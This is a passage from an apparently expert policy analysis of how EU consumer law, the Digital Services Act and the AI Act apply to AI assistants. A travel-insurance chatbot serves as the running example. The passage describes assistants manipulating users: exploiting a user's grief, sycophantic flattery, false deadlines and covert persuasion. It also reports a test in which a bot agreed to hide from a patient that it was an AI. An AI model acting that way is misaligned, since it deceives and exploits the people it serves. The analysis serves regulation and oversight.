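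Article 10, the main new rule on manipulation, forbids traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes almost entirely from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but that article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. Under Article 5, any breach would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to apply the general unfairness test.

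Article 10 also refers to a new part of the blacklist for "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that trick or pressure people. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the full blacklist has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making people think the highlighted option is the only one. The Commission could add to these ten without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

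The case for a blacklist is good because the general rules have not stopped dark patterns. A 2022 Commission study found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that existing law often already forbade them, but regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time.

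Under the directive, consumers can count as vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. In Article 5(3), the proposal keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement could presumably qualify, whatever the person's age or health.

The maximum fine would depend on who brings the case. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities bring a cross-border case, the maximum would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable, which is similar to the current rule.

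EU law counts insurance as a financial service. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, notes that the proposal's rules on AI agents exclude financial services. Article 10, however, seems to include them. A similar ban on manipulative interfaces has applied to financial services sold at a distance since June 2026, and the Commission plans to merge it into the new general rule. Member states could keep their own stricter rules for financial services, as they can today.

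### What industry and digital-rights groups object to

The technology industry's main complaint is duplication. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argues that the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and existing consumer law already cover dark patterns, and that the EU should enforce those rules consistently before it writes more. It also expects data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities to oversee the same chatbots. Busch and colleagues point out in their briefing that the proposal gives way to more specific laws where they overlap, but a company would still have to work out which law takes precedence.

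CCIA also warns that the blacklist could prohibit useful behaviour. A ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice might cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. This looks like a drafting problem, and an exception for security messages might solve it.

The argument over vulnerability is harder to settle. CCIA calls the new test vague and subjective, and fears that companies would have to monitor users and process sensitive information to find out who is in financial distress or struggling with an addiction. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation. Exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure, she says, and companies watch for such weaknesses and adapt to them. Many of these conditions would probably not be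 serious enough for Article 5(3).

CCIA's privacy point is weaker for assistants than for online shops, because people often type their troubles into the conversation unprompted, so the provider already holds the sensitive information. But a provider might have to scan conversations for signs of bereavement to be sure its assistant never exploits one, and few users would welcome that.

EDRi's sharpest criticism is about addictive features, which the proposal mostly handles with an off switch under Article 17. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that a company might argue that a feature can't be manipulative if users could have turned it off, and she wants lawmakers to rule out this defence. The blog's analysis found another gap in the rules on personalised advertising. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities,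 but the proposal's article on the subject bans only profiling-based adverts that are aimed at children or use sensitive data such as health records.

### Whether a conversation is an "online interface"

The lawmakers who first wrote these words were thinking of buttons, menus and countdown clocks. An assistant can pressure a user entirely through what it writes, even when the screen has only a text box and a send button.

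The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the courts apply this definition to Article 10, the assistant's app is plainly an interface. It is less clear that a sentence written by the model is part of how the company "designs, organises or operates" that interface. The most promising argument rests on "operates", because the company chooses the model, the system prompt and the post-training, and the replies are what the software does when it runs. It would also be odd if Article 10 prohibited a false countdown clock but not a reply falsely saying "you have ten minutes left".

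Article 29 of the proposal gives some support for a narrower reading. It bans any conduct that undermines the new digital rules, "including interface design", which suggests that the drafters saw interface design as one kind of conduct among several. Talking to a customer might be another. Some of the ten dark patterns are also hard to apply to speech, since a spoken recommendation has no button to highlight.

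A company that won this argument would still be subject to the general rules on unfair practices, which cover any statement or conduct directly connected with promoting or selling a product, including a sales conversation. But the authority would then have to prove that the conversation was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional standards, and that it was likely to change a decision. Article 10 would let the authority avoid that laborious process. Parliament could settle the matter by adding a few words to the definition.

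### Four ways to sell the same policy

Suppose the assistant recommends the dearer of two travel insurance policies. Its legal position depends on how it does so.

The assistant might make a true but one-sided argument. It tells the traveller that the more expensive policy pays hospital bills of up to €10 million, but doesn't mention that the cheaper one pays up to €5 million. The AI Act is very unlikely to apply, because there is no obvious manipulative technique and little harm. Consumer law forbids leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, but a seller doesn't have to advertise its rivals, so an insurer's own chatbot would probably be within the law. An assistant that had offered to compare the market would be at greater legal risk, because the traveller relied on it for the fact it left out. The proposed Act would change little here unless a court called the selection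 manipulative.

The easiest case is one where the assistant falsely says that the price expires in ten minutes. The directive's blacklist already covers false claims that an offer will last only a very short time, if the aim is to rush the buyer. The proposal would add false scarcity. Ströbele Romero reports that the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained dark patterns with the example of a false claim that only five items were left. Under the AI Act, the lie about the deadline would count as a deceptive technique, but the price of a travel policy would again fall short of significant harm. If the model simply made up the deadline, the company might deny any aim to rush the buyer, but the ordinary rule against misleading statements would still apply because it doesn't depend on intention.

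A harder case is an appeal to a fear the traveller has revealed. The traveller mentions that their father died in a hospital abroad, and the assistant asks them to picture their own family facing the bill. If the assistant exaggerates the danger, it probably breaches the blacklist, which bans materially inaccurate claims about risks to a consumer's personal security. If everything it says is true, the question is whether it exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the traveller's judgement. The directive already treats this as a factor in aggressive selling, provided the trader knew of the misfortune. When the directive was adopted in 2005, legislators had no reason to consider whether a company "knows" something that only its software has read. Article 5(3) of the proposal would make the traveller's case easier by recognising bereavement as a source of vulnerability. Article 5(1)(b)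 of the AI Act would not help, because grief is neither a disability nor an economic situation.

An ordinary worry about falling ill is different, because a law that stopped an adviser from discussing hospital cover with an anxious traveller would make advice worse. The useful distinction is probably between an assistant that uses the fear to choose relevant facts and one that uses it to make the traveller stop weighing them up.

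An assistant may also flatter users because it learned to in post-training, even though nobody designed it to. Suppose the traveller says that they have picked the more expensive policy, and the assistant congratulates them on a smart, well-researched choice, although the policy excludes the skiing they mentioned earlier. The Commission reads the AI Act as covering manipulation learned in this way, so the absence of a plan isn't a complete defence, but significant harm would be hard to show unless the traveller was injured while skiing. Under consumer law, the praise could mislead the traveller about whether the policy suits them. Praise that isn't misleading would be harder to challenge. An authority could argue that a company that knows about sycophancy and does nothing falls below professional standards, but there is no settled standard for how much flattery is too much.

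The proposal would help address flattery in one respect. As Sibony and colleagues point out, it states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which confirms an interpretation that had developed under the directive. Flattery that keeps someone talking could therefore count as influencing a transactional decision, even if they never buy anything.

### Proving a breach when every conversation differs

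A transcript of one conversation can be enough to prove a breach if the breach is a false statement. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a cable company could commit a misleading practice by giving wrong information to a single customer, even though it had not meant to mislead. Users of assistants can prove what they were told more easily than telephone customers can, because most apps keep the conversation.

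One transcript shows much less about slant, because the assistant may have had good reasons to recommend the more expensive policy. Only a comparison can reveal a pattern. An investigator can write a script for a simulated traveller, run it many times, then change one detail, such as whether the traveller mentions the dead father, and repeat the runs. If the assistant recommends the more expensive policy much more often to the bereaved traveller, it is responding to the bereavement.

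The number of runs depends on what the investigator is looking for. If an assistant inserts a hidden argument once in 30 conversations, about the rate in the eight-week study of covert persuasion, an investigator would need about 90 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To detect a jump from 40% to 70% in how often an assistant recommends a product, like the one in Li's experiment, an investigator would usually need a little over 40 conversations in each group. A jump from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 in each. An authority could run that many, since software can play the customer, but a consumer with a grievance probably couldn't.

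Simulated customers have drawbacks. They lack the months of stored chats that a real account has, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the case comes to court. They also show only what the assistant does, not how people react. To measure reactions, an authority would need an experiment with real people, like Salvi and colleagues' study of sponsored books. Even this doesn't identify which buyers would have chosen differently. Consumer law doesn't require that, because its test is the likely effect on an average consumer. The AI Act refers to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, which is harder to prove from averages.

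Albert and colleagues would shift some of this work to companies. They argue that unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture, and that a trader should have to show that its design doesn't exploit users. The company has the system prompt, the training records and its own test results, so it can assess this far more easily than anyone else. A reasonable compromise, which they quote from earlier work, is to require the company to provide an explanation and the relevant evidence once there is some sign of an unfair practice.

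Benchmarks offer a cheaper first check. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) put 660 prompts to 14 models from five companies and had other AI models judge the replies. It tested for six behaviours: favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to form a bond with the chatbot, sycophancy, claiming human qualities, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while supposedly rewording it. On average, the judges found the tested behaviour in 48% of replies, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%.

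The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, tested only single exchanges, and used models that are now long out of date, so the figures don't mean that half of what chatbots write is manipulative. Some of the categories are also not manipulation in any legal sense. A chatbot that claims to enjoy music, for example, has not distorted anybody's economic behaviour. The low score for sycophancy is hard to reconcile with how often models took the poster's side in Cheng's forum experiment, which suggests that results depend heavily on how the tester asks.

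A benchmark also can't show that a behaviour works. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a model in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success in changing what people believed or did. A regulator who ranked models by the number of manipulative sentences could penalise an ineffective model and pass a more harmful one. This matters less for the blacklist, because a false deadline is illegal whether or not anyone falls for it.

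### How AI companies treat manipulation

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories have to check whether a model is capable of such manipulation before they release it.

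Companies give different weight to the risk in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside cybersecurity and weapons, but removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it still has to assess the risk for models sold in Europe. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result.

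Both the code and Google DeepMind's threshold concern large-scale harm, so a model could routinely oversell travel insurance and still fall well short of either. The companies' instructions to their models are more relevant to everyday advice. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants, tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

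In the bereaved traveller's case, Anthropic's constitution is stricter than the law. It would rule out the flattery, and also a true but irrelevant reminder of the father's death, even if no court thought the traveller's judgement impaired. But a traveller can't sue Anthropic for breaking its constitution, and a model that has learned to flatter may flatter without anything like the discomfort the test relies on.

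## What recommender-system rules cover and where chatbots fall outside them

A ban on manipulation usually matters only after an assistant has misled someone, and an authority must then prove it. The EU's rules for recommender systems apply earlier, whether or not anyone has complained. A recommender system selects and orders existing items for a user, such as the posts in a social media feed. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain any recommender system they use, and the largest services must also offer an alternative and allow outside inspection. The EU adopted the Act a few weeks before ChatGPT launched, and wrote these rules for services that show people lists rather than for AI assistants.

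### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and explain their relative importance. A video service might say that it ranks clips mainly by how long similar viewers watched them, then by how recent they are. If users can choose between several orders, such as "newest first", the control must be easy to reach from the feed. Small companies are exempt.

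The heavier duties apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Article 38 requires these services to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that does not use profiling. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, interests or behaviour.

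Articles 34 and 35 require a company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*), and then take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, which under the Act include a high level of consumer protection. The assessment must consider recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system" (Verfassungsblog, 2023), a phrase broad enough to include a language model. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before it releases a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

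Outsiders then check the company's work. An independent auditor reviews compliance every year, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the company chooses the auditor. Article 40 gives vetted researchers the right to request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can use publicly accessible data from the service. In practice, access has been slow. Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and PPC Land (2026) reports that six were withdrawn.

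### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China acted slightly earlier than the EU. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must tell users clearly that an algorithm is making recommendations, and publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. They must offer an option that doesn't use personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off. Users can delete the labels a service attaches to them, such as "new parent" or "likes luxury travel".

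Some of the Chinese rules go further than the EU's. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. But outside scrutiny comes almost entirely from the state. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration and submit a self-assessment, while independent researchers have no right to data under the rules. The authorities also use the rules to control political content, so a democracy couldn't simply copy them.

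China's definition of algorithmic recommendation covers technology that generates content as well as technology that ranks or filters it, so an assistant that writes answers falls under the rules more easily than it does in the EU. In 2023 China nevertheless added separate measures for generative AI, which require public chatbots that can influence public opinion to register under the 2022 rules. Registration works for a chatbot, but the option to turn the algorithm off makes less sense, because a chatbot can't answer without generating text.

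### An answer instead of a list

Both sets of rules suit a feed well. Other people make the posts or products, so the company only selects and orders them. It can describe the order by naming what its system measures and tries to predict. A user who dislikes the order can switch to another and compare the two, because the same items are still there.

An assistant sometimes works like a recommender system. When ChatGPT shows a row of products, it selects them from a stock that other businesses supply, and OpenAI's help page on shopping already lists some of the factors behind the selection. A disclosure like the one in Article 27 would suit that row reasonably well. It would suit much less well a reply such as "I'd take the more expensive policy, given how worried you are about hospital bills", because the reason for choosing that existing policy arose during the conversation.

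Suppose the traveller wants to know the main parameters behind that recommendation. Some are easy to name: which insurers supply data to the assistant, how the search provider ranked their pages, the dates and destination, and the traveller's stated fear of illness. Stored notes about the traveller may also matter, and so may a system prompt that limits the assistant to two options. Leanings from post-training are harder to describe. The language model also has parameters in the engineering sense, but these are billions of numbers with no individual meaning, and publishing them would not help the traveller.

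Modern feeds also use neural networks, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a feed's operator can usually name what its network predicts for each item, such as the chance that the user will click. An assistant produces its recommendation as part of the text it predicts, without necessarily computing a score for each policy.

A company could still identify the main parameters by experiment. It could run the same insurance conversation many times, changing one detail at a time, to see which changes alter the recommendation most. The list of parameters would have to include the assistant's own questions. In Li's experiment, a one-sided question tilted the choice, so a notice that mentioned only "your stated preferences" would have been true but would have left out the cause.

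Even a careful notice would be general. A traveller who has lost a parent and one who wants something cheap would both read that the assistant considers "what you tell us about your trip", though the assistant might describe the same policy differently to each. Asking the assistant why it chose the policy doesn't reliably solve this, because its explanation is also generated text and can be plausible without giving the real reason.

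Consumer law may reach some of these recommendations where Article 27 does not. Since 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has treated the main ranking parameters as information that consumers need when a trader lets them search for products from different sellers. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology the trader uses, so a comparison site's chatbot that recommends one policy is probably covered. The duty excludes search engines, which have a similar duty under a 2019 regulation on fairness to business users. The Commission proposed repealing most of that regulation in 2025.

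### What an assistant without profiling would be

Article 38 is also hard to apply to conversation. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, should count as profiling. OpenAI might then comply by letting users turn memory off and open a temporary chat. But she points out that people can reveal their job, health worries, location and mood in a single session, and that the assistant uses this in its later answers.

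The GDPR's definition of profiling sets no minimum period. If the assistant infers from three messages that the traveller is anxious and not very sensitive to price, it has arguably evaluated personal aspects of the traveller, even if it retains nothing an hour later. Using the traveller's statement that they plan to ski is different, because the assistant is only carrying out a request for a policy that covers skiing. The two uses are hard to separate in practice, since the same sentence can state a requirement and reveal a weakness.

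There are at least three possible versions of a non-profiled option for the traveller:

- The assistant ignores everything stored from earlier conversations. This is simple to build, and ChatGPT users can already do much of it themselves.
- It also ignores earlier messages in the same conversation. The traveller would have to mention the skiing in every question, and most people would give up.
- It offers a plain list of the policies that cover the trip, sorted by price or another criterion that the traveller picks.

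The plain list is closest to what Article 38 gives the user of a feed, because the traveller can inspect it and compare it with the assistant's advice. Turning off memory gives the traveller much less to compare, because they can't tell what changed unless they ask twice, once with memory and once without. It might not make the assistant much less persuasive either, since information about the user accounted for only a small part of the effect in the 707-issue study.

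### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Online search engines in the EU must publish their user numbers at least every six months. In October 2025, OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*), far above the threshold of 45 million. In February 2026, the Commission was aiming to finish assessing whether to designate ChatGPT by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*.

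On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, a figure that Search Engine Journal traced to the company's disclosure for the six months to March. The only other services in the category had been Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. PPC Land notes that companies supply these figures themselves, and that the Commission publishes them without endorsing how the companies count users.

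The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* briefly describes ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, OpenAI did not contest the description, so the EU's courts may not rule on it soon.

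#### The argument over Article 3(j)

Article 3(j) of the Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Much of the debate before the designation was about whether a chatbot's written answer fits this definition.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT clearly meets the legal definition of a search engine when it searches the web. The words "in principle" in the definition allow for gaps, such as websites that block its crawlers, and even Google indexes only a fraction of what is online. "Any format" can include a paragraph of prose. They also cite a recital in the AI Act under which a chatbot may be used to provide a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into one output. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026)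 reached the same conclusion by looking at what the service does, and pointed out that the Commission had taken a similar functional approach when it fined the social network X in December 2025.

Joan Barata, a law professor whom Jahangir interviewed, was more doubtful. The Act regulates intermediaries, which transmit, temporarily store or host information, and ChatGPT didn't seem to him to fit any of these categories. He also wanted to distinguish tools that only help with a search from those that give elaborated answers, even if the answers began with a search.

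The words "in any format" answer part of this objection, but they don't show why a company that writes its own text is an intermediary. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT stores users' prompts at their request and therefore hosts information, though they accept that its outputs don't meet the definition of hosting. This may be enough to bring ChatGPT under the rules, but it is a strained basis for applying them, because the main risk to the traveller comes from the reply, not the stored question.

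Lorente and Gardhouse have a stronger argument when it comes to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up and publish for others. These resemble the user-made content on a social network, so Lorente and Gardhouse would treat ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine and platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, warns that the platform label comes with "safe harbour", which protects a company from liability for content its users upload. That protection probably wouldn't help much with ChatGPT's own replies, since under the DSA it covers only information that users provide. It would matter more for a custom GPT that a user had filled with illegal material.

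#### Chat without search

The 159.1 million figure counts users of search, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. They argue that answers from the model's training should also count as search, because they serve the same need and a model stores knowledge in a way that resembles an index. This seems a stretch, because a model that answers from training isn't searching any websites, and it would be hard to write a definition that included such a model but excluded a digital encyclopedia.

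Stan cites reporting by Politico that the designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of candidates in a local election, but it may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for. In the insurance conversation, a request for policies that cover skiing would probably trigger a search and so fall under the DSA. The question "is the more expensive one worth it for me?" might not, though it gives the assistant more room to persuade.

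Earlier designations offer only limited help. In January 2026 the European Commission also called WhatsApp a hybrid service, and designated it because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience. The Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) distinguishes Channels from private messaging. WhatsApp users can see which of the two they are using, but in ChatGPT, search and chat share one text box, and the model determines when to search. A legal duty could therefore start and stop several times in one conversation without the user noticing.

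Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest a way round this. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and they think the chat function is arguably one. The European Commission expects to gain powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system". The argument looks strong, because post-training and the system prompt can affect a reply whether or not ChatGPT searches first. OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of its search answers while ignoring the model that writes them. But until the Commission or a court takes a position, OpenAI can argue for a narrower reading.

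#### Which duties apply, and when

ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines. The additional duties begin four months after the European Commission notified OpenAI of its decision, which the Commission says means "by January 2027". Other dates have circulated, including the end of November in MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), but the Commission's date is the one to rely on. The stricter duties had therefore not been tested by early December 2026.

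A designated search engine's duties include risk assessment and mitigation, yearly audits, access for researchers, an option without profiling and a public archive of adverts. They may not include the duty in Article 27 to disclose ranking parameters. PPC Land writes that a designated search engine must disclose them, but the text of Article 27 applies to online platforms. Article 38 covers very large search engines and refers back to the requirements of Article 27, so a regulator could argue that both apply. But the Act defines a recommender system as something "used by an online platform", so it is unclear how even Article 38 works for a search engine. The Commission would do well to clarify this before January.

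### Ranking transparency and the AI notice

In paragraph 51 of its July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission treats the DSA's duty to disclose ranking parameters as complementary to the AI notice, the statement under Article 50(1) that a person is dealing with an AI. The two requirements have different purposes, and the DSA's duty concerns systems that "in principle" do not interact directly with users.

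The European Commission's guidelines define interaction under Article 50(1) of the AI Act as a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". They exclude recommender systems because a feed reacts to clicks but doesn't hold a conversation with the user. They also exclude AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing it. ChatGPT generates its answers, so it is an interactive system under the AI Act, and it is also a search engine under the DSA.

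The table compares the two kinds of rule.

| | DSA rules on recommender systems | AI notice under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object | How a service selects and orders information | Whether a person is dealing with a machine |
| Trigger | Use of a recommender system by an online platform; heavier duties after designation, from 45 million monthly EU users | An AI system meant to interact directly with people, whatever its size, unless its nature is obvious |
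| Information owed | Main parameters and their relative importance | A clear statement that it is an AI, at the latest at first contact |
| User control | Easy switching where several options exist; an option without profiling on the largest services | None |
| Outside scrutiny | Audits, researcher access and supervision by the Commission or national regulators | Market surveillance authorities; no audits or researcher access under this article |

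An assistant that recommends insurance performs the functions in both columns, but it isn't necessarily subject to both sets of requirements. The traveller will learn that they are talking to an AI. But if the assistant isn't part of an online platform, the DSA gives them no right to learn why it recommended one policy over another. Paragraph 51 doesn't create this gap, and its words "in principle" leave room for a system that both ranks and converses. Still, regulating ranking and conversation under separate laws makes sense only if each system does just one of them, and assistants do both.

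### Extending the old duties or writing new ones

A strong reason to apply the DSA to everything ChatGPT does is that it would give outsiders more access than the AI Act does. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that the AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to data. She also asked whether Article 40 of the DSA might cover training data or the model's weights (its internal numbers) when researchers need them to identify a systemic risk. Much of an assistant's persuasive power comes from post-training and instructions, so such access could show researchers what they cannot learn from the replies alone.

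Risk assessment also transfers well, because it doesn't depend on a list of items. A company can ask how often its assistant steers people towards worse products, whether the assistant ranks them or writes about them. Consumer protection is among the rights at stake, so the assessment could also include small losses spread over many travellers, which the AI Act's ban on manipulation may miss. It could also cover a risk that Lorente and Gardhouse identify, which is that a single coherent answer discourages the comparison that a page of search results encourages.

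OpenAI must reassess before it releases features with a critical impact on risk, but the law firm Slaughter and May points out that AI services change constantly and that there is little guidance on how to reassess them. An update can matter even when it adds no feature. The newer version of GPT-4o in the 707-issue study was more persuasive than the older one, though users would have seen the same name in the same app. If model updates don't count as new features, several could be released between yearly assessments without being assessed.

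Enforcement is even slower. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. At that pace, a first decision against ChatGPT would come in 2028, and OpenAI would probably have retired the model in question by then.

Privacy complicates researcher access. Posts on a social network are often public, but conversations with an assistant are mostly private and can contain medical or family secrets. The right to publicly accessible data therefore gives researchers little beyond published custom GPTs and shared chats. Researchers can run test conversations from their own accounts, though it is unclear whether Article 40 entitles them to do this on a large scale. Vetted researchers could ask for more, such as aggregate figures on how recommendations differ between groups of users.

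There are also good arguments for separate rules. Lorente and Gardhouse, who want the DSA to apply, accept that its safe-harbour logic may not make sense for systems that produce their own text, and leave open whether the AI Act is a better model. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, warns that the DSA's duties don't fit neatly with those in the AI Act and could sometimes conflict with them. Companies would also have to pay to comply with both. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of DSA compliance costs of up to €260 million a year for a single large platform. OpenAI can afford that, but it could discourage a smaller competitor from growing past the threshold.

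The threshold of 45 million monthly users creates a larger gap than the overlap does. An insurer's own chatbot will almost certainly never reach it, and neither will most comparison sites. Extending the DSA's heaviest duties to chat would not cover them, even though a company selling through its own chatbot has a more direct interest in the sale.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture of existing duties and new rules. The duties on risk, audits and research could cover everything a very large assistant does, since they already apply to the whole service. Articles 27 and 38 need replacements written for conversation, which should also apply to smaller assistants. A company could publish tests showing which details about a user change its recommendations most, and keep a record of the options the assistant considered and dropped. The traveller could ask for the full list of policies the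 assistant had found, in whatever order they chose.

These replacements would work best for shopping. When someone asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister, the assistant is not choosing from a list of options, and the details that change its answer are what the question is about. A published test could still measure how often the assistant takes the user's side.

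## Telling people at first contact that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers free and open-source systems too. It applies even to an insurer's own chatbot, which is too small for the heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act. It is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on an AI, and judge how far to trust it.

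The article is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect.

### Which systems need a notice

The guidelines set four conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

1. It is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and fixed, rule-based replies are not.
2. Its provider intends it to have two-way exchanges with people. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI may speak first. A face-recognition gate that only collects data doesn't qualify.
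3. The interaction is direct. The output reaches the person from the system itself, without a human who passes it on.
4. The other party is a human being, whether a consumer or a professional. Programs that exchange data in the background don't need to identify themselves.

The duty falls on the provider, not the deployer. If an insurer uses a chatbot that another company supplies under the supplier's own name, the supplier must build in the notice. If the insurer modifies the chatbot and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. Article 50(1) doesn't seem to penalise a deployer that only switches off the supplier's notice, although misleading customers this way could break consumer law.

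### When and how to give the notice

Article 50(5) requires a "clear and distinguishable" notice no later than the first interaction. The Commission reads this to mean that a chatbot should give the notice at least once at the start of a session, to every new person it deals with. The notice must be easy to spot and understand, and usable by people with disabilities.

Providers can choose the format. A chatbot can display a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" or introduce itself as an AI in its greeting. A voice assistant can say it is an AI when the call begins, and an email from an AI agent can carry a label at the top. Icons and coloured frames can reinforce the words. A distinctive tone can help people with impaired sight but isn't enough without a spoken statement.

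The Commission considers several other methods insufficient on their own:

- a statement only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a watermark or other marking that software can detect but the user can't see
- an ambiguous label such as "assistant", or a human-like image that could mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

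One prominent notice is usually enough, partly because people stop noticing banners they see all the time. But the Commission lists insurance among the areas where users are more likely to be misled and periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. The travel insurance chatbot may therefore need to remind users during the conversation that it is an AI, as well as telling them at the start.

The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. This is harder to guarantee than a banner, because the model writes the answer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill on bot disclosure, describes a test that *WIRED* ran on a customer service bot from Bland AI. Although the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, it agreed to hide this in a mock call from a dermatology office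 and promised that the patient "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

### When no notice is needed

A provider that relies on the exception for obvious cases must be able to justify it. The Commission describes an assessment in three steps.

The provider first identifies the audience, which includes the intended customers and anyone else reasonably likely to use the system. If anyone can open the chatbot on a public website, the audience is the general public.

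Next, the provider considers how well informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is. Trained professionals count as better informed. The provider must expect less of an audience that includes children, older people or people with disabilities, and must consider how familiar its members are with AI.

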